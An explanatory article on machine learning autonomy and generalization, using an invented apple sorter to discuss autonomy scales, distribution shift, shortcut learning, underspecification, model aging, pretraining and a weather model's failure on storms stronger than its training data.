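# Can trained machine learning systems work on their own, and how far does what they learned carry over?

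## What does it mean for a trained system to work on its own?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer program gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training, a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, using examples or trial and error until the model does a task well. During deployment, people use the trained model on real cases. Trained models now forecast the weather, read medical scans, drive taxis and do office work on computers.

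Whether a trained system can do its task without people, as is often claimed, depends on what "without people" means and on how closely the cases in deployment resemble the cases in training. Both points are easiest to see in a small example, such as a machine that sorts apples.

### An apple sorter, before and after training

Suppose apples travel along a belt in a packing house and workers pick out the bruised and rotten ones by eye. According to *Damage–Safety Trade-Offs in the Transition of Apple Harvesting Methods*, a review of picking and handling methods, human sorters catch obvious decay and large abrasions but mostly miss early bruising, and their strictness varies with fatigue, lighting and experience. So the managers want a camera to do the job.

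Their engineers photograph, say, 20,000 apples on the belt, and the workers label each photo "sound" or "defective". The model gives each photo a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means "defective". Its weights start at arbitrary values, so its first scores are arbitrary too. For each photo, a training program compares the score with the worker's label, calculates how to change each weight to bring the two closer, and adjusts all the weights slightly. After many passes through the photos, the scores agree with the labels nearly every time. The engineers hold some photos back from training and check the model on those, because a model can do well on its training photos just by fitting details peculiar to them.

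Nobody wrote down what a bruise looks like. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes this as the main difference from older engineering. A conventional component has a written specification, whereas a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, so errors in the examples become errors in the specification. If the workers overlooked early bruises when they labelled the photos, the model learns to let early bruises through.

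Then deployment begins. The camera photographs each apple, the model scores it, and a flap pushes every apple above a certain score into the juice bin. The weights are now frozen, as they are in most deployed models. The model scores the ten-millionth apple with the same weights as the first, and the sorter doesn't improve unless somebody trains it again.

So the claim has a good deal of truth. Nobody has to label apples any more, write sorting rules, or look at each fruit. But a fair amount of work remains, and most of it is easy to overlook because it happens away from the belt.

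People chose the sorter's goal. "Defective" here means bruised or rotten, but it could have included small, misshapen or pale, and a sorter trained on those labels would throw out different apples. People also chose the hardware and which apples to photograph, in which season and under which lamps. *Multi-Camera-Based Sorting System for Surface Defects of Apples* points out that a single camera above the belt captures only one side of the fruit unless something turns it. The sorter would then miss a bruise on the underside, however good its model was.

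Someone must also set the cut-off score at which the flap moves. In an invented example, 500 of 10,000 apples are defective. With a high cut-off, the sorter might catch 450 of them and reject 95 sound apples, while a lower one might catch 490 and reject 570 sound apples. The better choice depends on what a supermarket charges for a rotten apple and what the juice factory pays for a sound one, and the photographs show neither amount.

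The daily jobs come after that. A worker opens a few boxes at the end of the line and checks them, because the sorter runs just as smoothly when it is wrong. Another deals with exceptions, such as a glove on the belt or two apples stuck together. When the growers plant a new variety, the engineers collect photos, get them labeled and retrain the sorter. The National Academies call this cycle the "outer loop" and consider it necessary for any system in an open world, meaning one where new kinds of things turn up even under the conditions the designers planned for.

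### When the apples change

The training photos showed certain apple varieties under certain lamps, with a certain share of bruised fruit. This mix of cases, including how often each kind appears, is the training distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between that mix and the mix in deployment. A case is out-of-distribution if training rarely or never covered its kind. For example, an apple with naturally rough brown skin is out-of-distribution for a sorter trained only on photos of smooth red apples.

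Shift can occur when cases that were rare in training become common, even if nothing new appears. After a hailstorm, for example, every third apple may have kinds of damage that were rare in the training data. Learning methods tend to accept more mistakes on rare cases in return for fewer on common ones, so errors rise when the rare cases become common. The National Academies list this change in frequency as one of three causes of shift. The other two are training data that leave out some of the conditions in which the system will run, and training data that come from a simulation.

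Engineers sometimes accept a shift from the start because the right data are hard to get. *A Two-Stage Detection-Tracking Framework for Stable Apple Quality Inspection* (2026) describes a real system similar to the invented sorter. One component had already learned to find apples in orchard photos taken in natural light. A second was trained on pictures of fresh, bruised, rotten and scabbed fruit taken under controlled conditions. The paper evaluates the combination on video from an industrial conveyor belt, a setting unlike either source of pictures.

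### Three claims in one phrase

When people say that the apple sorter "works on its own", they may mean that it runs without a person at each step, that it performs well without one, or that the packing house can leave it with nobody responsible for it. People switch between these meanings without noticing, but each requires different evidence.

A trained system is autonomous, in the sense used here, if its output takes effect without a person approving it first. This depends on how people connect the parts. An apple sorter is autonomous if engineers wire its model to the flap that diverts the apples, but not if they wire the same model, with the same weights, to a screen beside a worker who presses a button. Autonomy doesn't require the system to work well, so a sorter that rejects every apple can still be fully autonomous.

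A measurement of how well a system performs covers only the conditions of the test. It also needs a comparison, because the sorter will make mistakes but so did the tired workers it replaced, and a fair test counts the mistakes of both.

Responsibility is a separate matter because it concerns what people owe one another. Somebody has to deal with the supermarket when it sends back a lorry-load of fruit, and somebody has the authority to stop the belt. Good performance reduces this work, perhaps to checking a box once a week if the stakes are low, but it's hard to see how the work could disappear. People know the sorter still performs well because somebody checks the boxes. If a packing house stopped checking because the sorter was reliable, it would soon have no evidence that the sorter was still reliable.

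### Scales of autonomy

Many arrangements fall between a worker with a button and a sorter wired to a flap, and researchers have been grading them for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of AI agents, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely. At the lowest level, the human does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the human approves. One level higher, it acts unless the human vetoes the action in time. At the highest level, the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

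A single ladder of automation levels cannot describe a job whose parts are automated to different degrees. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each stage can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the packing house, the camera acquires the information, the model analyses it, the cut-off determines the action and the flap carries it out. The managers could automate the first two stages completely and leave the rest to a worker with a screen, and a single level for the whole machine would hide that difference. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens intended their four-stage model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They started from the observation that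 automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, the worker who used to handle apples now inspects boxes, which takes a different skill.

The best-known scale is for cars. SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, defines six levels, from 0 to 5, in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 2 the system steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road and supervises. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when it issues a request. At Level 4 it also handles its own failures, for instance by pulling over, and the person in the driver's seat is a passenger. Level 5 removes Level 4's restrictions on place, time and weather, except in conditions that a competent human driver couldn't handle either, such as a white-out.

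Below Level 5, each system has an operating domain ("operational design domain" in the standard), the stated conditions in which its makers intend it to run or regulators allow it to. The domain can cover roads, weather, light, speed and geography. One example in the standard is a truck that collects parts inside a fenced seaport and takes them along one set route to a distribution centre 30 miles away, in daylight only. A system's level means very little without its domain. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for many decades, but SAE International considers a Level 3 system for open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather harder to build.

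The apple sorter could also have an operating domain: two named varieties, dry fruit, the original lamps and a maximum belt speed. The operating domain is where people have decided the machine should run, while the training distribution describes the data it learned from, so the two may not match. If the managers declare the sorter fit for wet fruit but no training photo showed a wet apple, the machine can be inside its operating domain but outside its training distribution.

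The driving levels describe what a system's designers intend the human and the machine to do, though readers often take them for grades of quality. SAE International points out that the manufacturer assigns the level and that no set of tests can settle it. A prototype intended for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver sits ready to intervene, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still counts as the person ready to take over. The level therefore concerns the first of the three claims, and only as an intention. Critics object that such scales describe the automation but neglect how driver and machine actually work together, and the case of the sleeping user suggests that they have a point.

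The levels also do not settle who is responsible. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page chart from the US road safety regulator, describes a Level 4 system as "fully responsible for driving tasks" within limited service areas, meaning that the system does the driving. A company still picks the service area and maintains the cars, and its staff may advise a stuck car remotely. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" for cars, partly because it obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help. The other reason is that the word suggests self-government in law, while even the most advanced systems follow algorithms and users' commands.

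### Grading AI agents by what the user does

An AI agent is a language model (a model trained on large amounts of text) that takes actions in a loop, such as running code, browsing or sending messages, to finish a task. Unlike a self-driving car, it has no road or service area to define its limits. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes grading agents by the role left to the user. The paper uses the same example at all five levels, a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, tools and computer also stay the same.

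| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Suggests search terms, summarises on request | Plans and runs the whole project |
| 2, collaborator | Drafts a plan and takes a share of the tasks | Edits the plan, does the rest, takes over at any time |
| 3, consultant | Leads the work and asks for expertise and preferences | Comments, pauses the work, requests changes |
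| 4, approver | Works alone until it meets a login page or a consequential step | Supplies the password, approves or rejects |
| 5, observer | Does everything, including working around obstacles | Reads the activity log, uses an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They distinguish it from capability, which is how well the agent does on tests, and from agency, which is roughly how much it is able to do. An agent that can only call a calculator, but does so all day with nobody watching, has high autonomy and low agency. The apple sorter is similar, since nobody approves its decisions and it can only move a flap.

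Some researchers separate autonomy from capability less firmly. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions and benchmarks, also covers an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, who expect higher levels of autonomy to come as general capability grows. Feng and colleagues have a good reply in their example, in which the Level 1 agent is as capable as the Level 5 agent but leaves the planning to the user because its developers want it to. However, their proposed test of autonomy measures how much help an agent needs, which falls as ability rises, so the resulting level can hardly be independent of capability. The tester first runs the agent alone and rates it Level 5 if it reaches a set success rate. If it fails, a standby user gives increasing help until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level.

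*Defining AI Agents* also repeats a judgement from 2025 that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Under the five-level scheme, an agent that runs undisturbed for a whole day is still not fully autonomous (Level 5) if its user could have corrected it during that time. The judgement therefore doesn't measure how long agents can run unattended.

An agent's behavior can change even though its model's weights usually stay fixed during use, like the sorter's. The model's output depends on its context, which consists of the instructions, files, web pages and earlier results that the software feeds into it for the task. Many agents also write notes to a file and read them back later, so one session can affect later ones. The developer can also replace the model with a newer version.

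Small changes around the model can matter too. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains a tool for altering a database and should then ask for approval in new situations. They propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. If any of these changes, the certificate may lapse and the developer must apply to renew it, though a minor update could get a quicker review.

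## Why should what was learned hold for new cases?

A packing house that buys an apple sorter needs it to work on apples that nobody has photographed yet. To estimate how well it will work, engineers run a held-out test, counting the model's mistakes on photos they kept out of training. That count predicts how the sorter will do in use if the new apples come from the same distribution as the photographed ones, but the prediction can be badly wrong if they don't.

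### The same-distribution guarantee

The held-out test works like an opinion poll. If future apples are of the same kinds in the same proportions as those in the held-out photos, the photos are a random sample of them, and the model's error rate on the sample will be close to its error rate overall. Suppose the model gets 95.2% of 2,000 held-out photos right. The usual margin of error for a proportion p measured on n cases is 2 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or about one percentage point here. Even without a theory of bruises, the engineers can expect the model to get roughly 94% to 96% of next month's apples right.

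According to *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), most machine learning research assumes a single fixed distribution, and under that assumption even the error on the training examples comes close to the true error, if there is enough data and the set of candidate models isn't too flexible. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the held-out result as a contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution.

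The guarantee from held-out testing covers only average performance, so an apple sorter can meet it while failing on every apple of a rare variety. It also requires the held-out photos to be drawn independently. If the camera took three pictures of each apple, and pictures of the same apple ended up in both the training and held-out sets, a model that had merely memorised its training photos would score well.

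### The same sorter under different lamps

Suppose the sorter is right on 98% of bright photos and 70% of dim ones. While the engineers collect their data, 90% of the photos are bright, so the overall score is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 70 = 95.2%. In winter some lamps fail and only 40% of the photos are bright, so the score falls to 0.4 × 98 + 0.6 × 70 = 81.2%. On a day with 10,000 apples, the number of mistakes rises from 480 to 1,880, although the model's weights have not changed.

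The engineers could have predicted the drop if they had scored bright and dim photos separately and known how many lamps would fail. Their estimate would still have been rough, because only about 200 of the 2,000 held-out photos were dim, which gives a margin of six points either way on the 70%. If no photos had been dim, they would have had no figure for dim apples.

Researchers sort such changes by what stays the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the standard definitions, where x is the input (here the photo) and y is the correct answer (sound or defective).

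In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but the correct answer for each input does not. The failing lamps are an example, since a bruised apple is still bruised in poor light. The sorter does worse because it was trained on few dim photos and did not learn to classify them well.

In *label shift*, the proportions of the answers change, but the inputs that belong to each answer look the same as before. The cut-off in the earlier example catches 90% of defective apples and wrongly rejects 1% of sound ones. When 5% of the fruit is defective, about one in 190 of the apples sent to the supermarket is bad. After a wet summer in which 20% is defective, about one in 40 is bad, even though the sorter handles each kind of apple as well as it did before.

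*Concept drift*, which Zhao calls concept shift, is a change in the correct answer for the same input. If the supermarket starts accepting apples with a little scab, photos that used to count as "defective" now count as "sound". More photos won't reveal this, because the photos haven't changed, so somebody has to supply new labels.

Real changes often combine more than one kind of shift. The hailstorm, for example, changes both the share of defective apples and how the damage looks. Zhao warns against classifying a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable is stable, since the methods for correcting each kind depend on that stability.

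### How much worse can it get?

Ben-David and colleagues asked what a model's error in one setting implies about its error in another. Their answer concerns a classifier h that gives one of two answers and that training picks from a fixed set of possible classifiers:

new error of h ≤ old error of h + ½d + λ

The old error is the rate of mistakes in the training setting, which a held-out test can measure.

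The quantity d measures how much the two settings differ for this set of classifiers. Each pair of classifiers in the set disagrees at one rate in the old setting and possibly at another in the new one, and d is twice the largest difference between those two rates for any pair.

λ is the lowest sum of old error and new error that any single classifier in the set achieves. It is small only if one classifier can do well in both settings.

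To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The new error of h is at most the new error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the new setting. By the definition of d, this rate is at most ½d higher than in the old setting. In the old setting, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the old error of h plus the old error of h*. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

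The sorter's error on the old photos is 4.8%. Suppose the best shared classifier gets 1% of the old photos wrong and 2% of the new ones, so λ is 3%. If the model is flexible enough to treat dim photos quite separately from bright ones, the set contains two classifiers that agree on every bright photo and disagree on every dim one. They disagree on 10% of the old photos and 60% of the new, so ½d is 50 points. The bound then allows an error of up to 57.8%, while the actual error is 18.8% and a coin toss would give 50%. So for flexible models the bound can be too loose to predict the error, and it is more useful for explaining what can go wrong.

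Engineers can estimate d without any new labels, using unlabelled photos from both settings. This adds a term to the bound that shrinks as the photos accumulate. A simpler, closely related measure comes from training a classifier to tell old photos from new ones. If it can hardly do so, the settings are similar as far as that kind of classifier can detect. Engineers can't check λ in either way, because it depends on the correct answers in the new setting. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that learned from many users' mail and now serves a new user. The new user's mail is different, but the filter can still be expected to help if people mostly agree on what counts as spam. Unlabelled mail can't confirm that they do, so this has to be assumed.

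### Why something has to stay the same

No training method removes the need for such an assumption, as Zhao shows in a short proof. Suppose some kind of input never occurs in training but does occur in use, such as apples with rough brown skin. In one orchard, the roughness is a harmless trait of the variety, and in another it is a disease. The smooth red apples are identical in both orchards, so both produce the same training photos with the same labels, and any training method that uses only those photos produces the same sorter for both. That sorter has to be wrong about rough apples in one of the two orchards. More photos of smooth apples or a better algorithm wouldn't help.

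A companion result, in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), covers less extreme cases, where a method has labelled examples from the old setting and unlabelled ones from the new. Ben David, Lu and colleagues proved that even if the correct answer for each input never changes, success can't be guaranteed unless the inputs in the two settings are similar and some available classifier does well in both. They also examined a popular remedy, giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. In some pairs of tasks that look identical in all the data available for training, it helps a great deal in one task and does serious damage in the other.

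When learned behaviour holds in a new setting, the model has learned something that is true in both settings. For example, bruises darken the flesh of fruit in the same way in every orchard, so a fruit-sorting model that responds to the darkening has a good chance of working in other orchards. However, a held-out test can't establish that the model is responding to the darkening.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

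Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a decision rule a *shortcut* if it does well on the standard test but fails when conditions change. In a simple experiment, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures that followed this pattern, but did no better than guessing on pictures that broke it, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes.

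The training pictures allowed at least three rules: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three fit the training data and pass a held-out test with the same pattern. People would choose shape without thinking, but nothing in the pictures favours it. The model's design has some influence on which rule it learns. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have used position in this way.

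Shortcuts in ordinary photographs are harder to see. Geirhos and colleagues collect cases in which a network recognised cows on grass but not on a beach, or labelled an empty green hillside as a "herd of grazing sheep". Networks that relied on surface texture classified a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. A program that looked for pneumonia on X-rays had partly learned to recognise which hospital took the scan. Animals use shortcuts too. Rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze were smelling the paint, and failed once the researchers controlled for smell.

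The apple sorter could learn a shortcut if, say, workers photographed most of the defective apples on the evening shift, when the lamps were yellower. Yellow light would then predict defects in both the training photos and the held-out photos. Nobody would notice the problem until someone tested the sorter on bruised apples in the morning.

Collecting more data of the same sort doesn't reliably help. Geirhos and colleagues argue that systematic biases persist even in very large datasets, because cows usually do stand on grass. The variety of the data matters more. A training method can in principle detect that the link between lamp colour and defects is unstable if the link differs from one batch of photos to the next, but not if every batch has the same quirk. In systems that act, the same ambiguity can lead a system to pursue the wrong goal while keeping its skills.

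### Equal scores, different models

An engineer could find the star-and-moon network's failure once and correct it. D'Amour and colleagues describe a less predictable problem, *underspecification*, in which the same training procedure on the same data can produce many models that score equally well on the held-out test but behave differently elsewhere.

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic forecast. A standard model of epidemics has two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the number of days D they stay infectious. In the first weeks, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts show only that difference. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and one with β = 0.7 and D = 2 both grow at 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But in the model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first disease and about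 4.5% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the starting guess for D, an arbitrary choice, determined the forecast.

They then looked for the same effect in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large collection of photos sorted into 1,000 classes. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. They also took a larger network, BiT, already trained on a separate collection of about 300 million images, and adapted it to ImageNet 30 times with different random choices. They tested all the models on corrupted versions of the ImageNet test photos and on ObjectNet, a crowdsourced set of photos of everyday objects in varied positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies in percentage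 points.

| Test photos | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet test | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The 50 copies of ResNet-50 had nearly the same scores on the standard test. On pixelated photos, the spread between their scores was more than 20 times as large, and a copy's standard score did not reliably predict its score there. Any two copies gave different answers on 16% of the standard photos and on 51% of the ObjectNet photos.

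Some of the larger gaps come from very severe damage to the images (the table uses the benchmark's highest corruption level), and the average fall in accuracy is much bigger than the differences between copies. Still, the effect also appeared in quite different kinds of data. For instance, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions of a genetic score that predicts pressure inside the eye by choosing different stand-ins for groups of closely linked genetic variants. The versions did about equally well on British participants but varied far more on participants from other backgrounds, and a version's rank in one group was only weakly related to its rank in the other (a correlation of 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

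Researchers trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, from scratch and adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The models all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard measure. But they differed widely in how closely their associations of professions with men or women matched US employment figures, with correlations ranging from 0.3 to 0.7. Someone who checked only the standard score could not have told how closely a given model followed those figures.

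Because of underspecification, engineers have to repeat the dim-light test every time they retrain the sorter. Suppose a sorter does well in thorough tests under dim lamps, and an engineer retrains it the next season to add a new variety of apple. The new sorter may match the old one on the held-out photos and still differ from it under dim lamps.

### What happened when researchers rebuilt the tests

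The best-known check on the same-distribution guarantee is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could to try to keep the distribution fixed. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. On a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images, it was 3 to 15 points lower.

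Models that did better on the old test set also did better on the new one, by a wider margin. If a decade of research had over-tuned models to the old set, as some suspected, that pattern should have been weaker. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced most of the ImageNet drop to the way the new images had been matched to the old. The matching relied on estimates of how often human labellers agreed with a label, and noise in those estimates made the new set harder than intended. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. The drop is therefore weaker evidence that models are fragile than it first seemed, though it does show how hard it is to draw from the same distribution twice, even on purpose.

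WILDS, a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, tests how well models work in settings that differ from those they were trained on. Its ten datasets cover shifts that occur in practice, such as wildlife cameras at new locations and satellite images from later years. On all ten, models trained with standard methods were substantially less accurate in the new settings, and the special training methods available at the time didn't close the gap. Summarizing WILDS and a similar benchmark, DomainBed, Zhao concludes that data coverage and careful tuning can matter as much as the choice of a method designed for shift.

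In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues reported a more encouraging pattern. They compared many models' accuracy on a familiar test with their accuracy on a shifted one. For a wide range of shifts, including variants of ImageNet and the satellite and wildlife data from WILDS, the two accuracies fell close to a straight line when plotted against each other on a rescaled axis, so models that did better on the familiar test also tended to do better on the shifted one. Accuracy was still lower on the shifted test, but choosing the model with the best familiar-test score was usually sensible.

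Miller and colleagues' finding fits with underspecification because they compared models whose test scores ranged widely, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared copies whose scores were nearly identical. A network that scores 85% will usually transfer better than one that scores 60%, but test scores can't show which of fifty networks that all score 76% will transfer best. The correlation also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found it was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for a set of tissue images, and Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real data on which models that did better on familiar kinds of cases did worse on new ones.

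### How models age

Cases keep changing while a model's weights stay frozen, so a shift can occur even at the same site with the same camera. Ben-David's *Domain Adaptation*, a summary of his research topic, gives change over time as one reason the same-distribution assumption may not hold. For language models, Zhao's examples are new laws, new tools and new ways of writing requests.

As a trained system ages, its accuracy can fall too slowly for routine checks to detect. Suppose the sorter is correct on 96% of the old apple variety and 80% of a new one, and growers replace a tenth of their trees with the new variety each year. Accuracy falls from 96% to 94.4% after one year, 92.8% after two and 91.2% after three. A monthly check of 200 apples has a margin of error of nearly three points, so a drop of 1.6 points from the same month a year earlier would not stand out. After three years, however,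 the sorter makes more than twice as many mistakes as it did at the start.

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four standard kinds of model on data from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather. In 91% of cases, quality fell as time passed since the last training. Some models declined gradually, while others held steady for a long time and then failed abruptly, which makes retraining harder to plan.

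Retraining needs fresh labels, and there are usually few of them compared with the old ones. Training on the old data alone ignores the change in setting, and training on the new data alone leaves too few examples, so Ben-David and colleagues minimise a weighted average of the error on each. The best weight depends on how many examples there are of each kind and how much the settings differ. In their experiments on classifying text as positive or negative, weights between the extremes did better than using either source alone or counting every example equally.

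### Does broad pretraining widen the reach?

Most large models now go through *pretraining*, a first stage of training on a huge and varied body of text or images, before developers adapt them to particular tasks. One effect is that fewer cases are new. If the 300 million images include dim photos, beaches with cows and apples with rough skin, a sorter built on that model has already had some exposure to them.

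The comparison of ResNet-50 and BiT is consistent with a large benefit from pretraining. BiT gained about 10 points on the standard test but 26 on ObjectNet and more than 35 on pixelated, low-contrast and blurred photos. BiT was also a bigger network, so the gains can't all be credited to pretraining. It still lost about a third of its accuracy or more on most of the altered photos, and the spread between its copies was still five times as large on ObjectNet as on the corresponding standard photos. All 30 copies shared the same pretraining, so the spread came from the short final stage of training alone.

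Pretraining gives a model broad ability, but developers usually go on to train it on their own tasks, and how far that later learning carries over is a separate question. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this with programming puzzles in *The Generalization Spectrum*. They trained a small pretrained language model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on 64 puzzles and tested it at five distances from that training. In one training puzzle, the model must work out whether a character can cross a two-row maze as some squares turn to lava. The nearest test repeats the same puzzle. The second requires a solution in C++ when the reference solution is in Python. The third changes the story, so that the maze becomes two railway lines with segments closing for repairs, but the required calculation is identical. The fourth is a different puzzle from the same broad family, here one about bus routes between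 cities, and the fifth is a puzzle with no intended connection to the first.

The model learned in three ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, training adjusted its weights to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it tried its own solutions and received a reward when one passed every test. For *in-context learning*, the researchers kept its weights fixed and put one worked solution in its context before the new puzzle. Some methods memorise faster than others, so Zhang and colleagues compared fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at points where they did equally well on the practice puzzles. The table shows the percentage of attempts that solved the puzzle, with the two trained versions at about 60% on the practice set.

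| Puzzle | Before learning | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Worked solution in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as practised | 26 | 61 | 60 | 65 |
| Same, in C++ | 24 | 41 | 54 | 57 |
| Same task, new story | 29 | 31 | 38 | 63 |
| Same family | 24 | 19 | 33 | 17 |
| No intended link | 22 | 22 | 35 | 10 |

Fine-tuning added 35 points on the practised puzzles, 17 when the language changed and only 2 when the story changed. Beyond that, it either didn't help or made results worse. Part of the problem was that the fine-tuned model imitated surface features. On average, 17.6% of its C++ programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5% after reinforcement learning. A worked solution in the context carried over very well to a new story, but with a loosely related or unrelated example, the model did worse than with no example.

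Reinforcement learning produced gains at every distance from the practised puzzles, but the gain shrank from 35 points on those puzzles to about 10 once the story changed. It was slightly higher on unconnected puzzles (13 points) than on puzzles from the same family (9 points). This may mean that the gain on unconnected puzzles reflects a general improvement at this type of exercise and has little to do with the particular puzzles practised.

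Reinforcement learning's advantage on distant puzzles is also less secure than it appears in the table. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 256 practice puzzles, and again with a different model of 8 billion weights, reinforcement learning stayed ahead on nearby puzzles, but all the methods performed about the same on distant ones. Hints during training let the model learn its practice puzzles in 60 or 70 steps instead of 170, but it then did worse on distant puzzles.

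These results come from small models and automatically marked puzzles, and larger models with far more practice material might generalize further. With pretraining alone, the models scored between 22% and 29% at every distance, since no puzzle was closer to the training material than any other until practice began. A company that trains a general model on its own paperwork should therefore expect the largest gains on paperwork that closely resembles the examples. It should measure performance on other paperwork separately, because good results on familiar documents are little evidence of how far the improvement extends.

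## Can a system handle conditions its training never covered?

When a large model handles an unusual case, it's usually unclear whether its training covered something similar, because nobody can list everything that 300 million training images contain. Experiments in weather forecasting and the board game Go provide clearer evidence. Researchers deleted the strongest storms from a forecasting model's training data, then tested it on such storms. In Go, researchers trained opponents to steer a superhuman program into positions that its practice games had barely prepared it for.

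### Interpolation and extrapolation

A model *interpolates* when it predicts a case between its training examples and *extrapolates* when it predicts one beyond them. Suppose students drop a steel ball, film the first two seconds of its fall and train three models to predict how far it has fallen after t seconds. The true distance is about 5t² metres, so the distances in the training examples run from 0 to 20 metres.

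One model is a formula, a × t², and training only has to find a. Another is a small neural network of a common type, whose output is a chain of straight segments. The last finds the most similar training examples and averages them. With enough examples, all of them are nearly right at 1.5 seconds, where the answer is about 11 metres.

At 4 seconds the ball has fallen 80 metres, as the formula predicts. The neural network extends its last segment and predicts about 60, and the averaging model predicts about 20, because an average can't exceed the largest example. A held-out test on times up to two seconds would not have shown these differences.

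### A forecasting model without strong cyclones

Conventional weather forecasts come from physics-based models, which solve equations for the motion, heat and moisture of the air. A learned model replaces most or all of those equations with a neural network. It is usually trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather worldwide that combines observations with a physics-based model. The network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment, and training adjusts its weights until its output is close to the state a few hours later. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that, in use, the model feeds its own predictions back in as input, so twenty six-hour steps make a five-day forecast.

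The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2025) put its learned model, AIFS, into operation alongside its physics-based model on 25 February 2025. It reported gains of up to 20% on measures including tropical cyclone tracks, with about a thousandth of the energy use per forecast. In July 2025, ECMWF added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts at a time. AIFS still relies on the physics-based system. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), learned weather models mostly depend on ERA5 and on the physics-based system's estimates of current weather for both training and forecasting.

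In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how such a model handles a storm stronger than any in its training data. ("Gray swan" is their term for an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.) They trained FourCastNet, an early learned model, from scratch on five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, with five copies for each version. They tested the copies on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached roughly Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale. "Strong" in the table means roughly Category 3 or above.

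| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
| Everything with a strong tropical cyclone, also a quarter | Far too weak |
| Everything with a strong cyclone in the Western Pacific | Clearly better than with no strong cyclones, for storms in that ocean |
| Everything with a strong cyclone in the North Atlantic | Clearly better than with no strong cyclones, for storms in that ocean |

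Meteorologists gauge a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, where lower means stronger. Sun and colleagues trained a model without strong cyclones by removing everything below 988 hectopascals in the tropics, and they counted a test storm as Category 5 below 970. The model's forecasts barely got below 980. When the researchers started it from a storm stronger than any in its training, it forecast that the storm would weaken. Similarly, *WIND* (2026) notes that when researchers start learned models from a warmer world, the forecasts drift back towards the climate of the training years.

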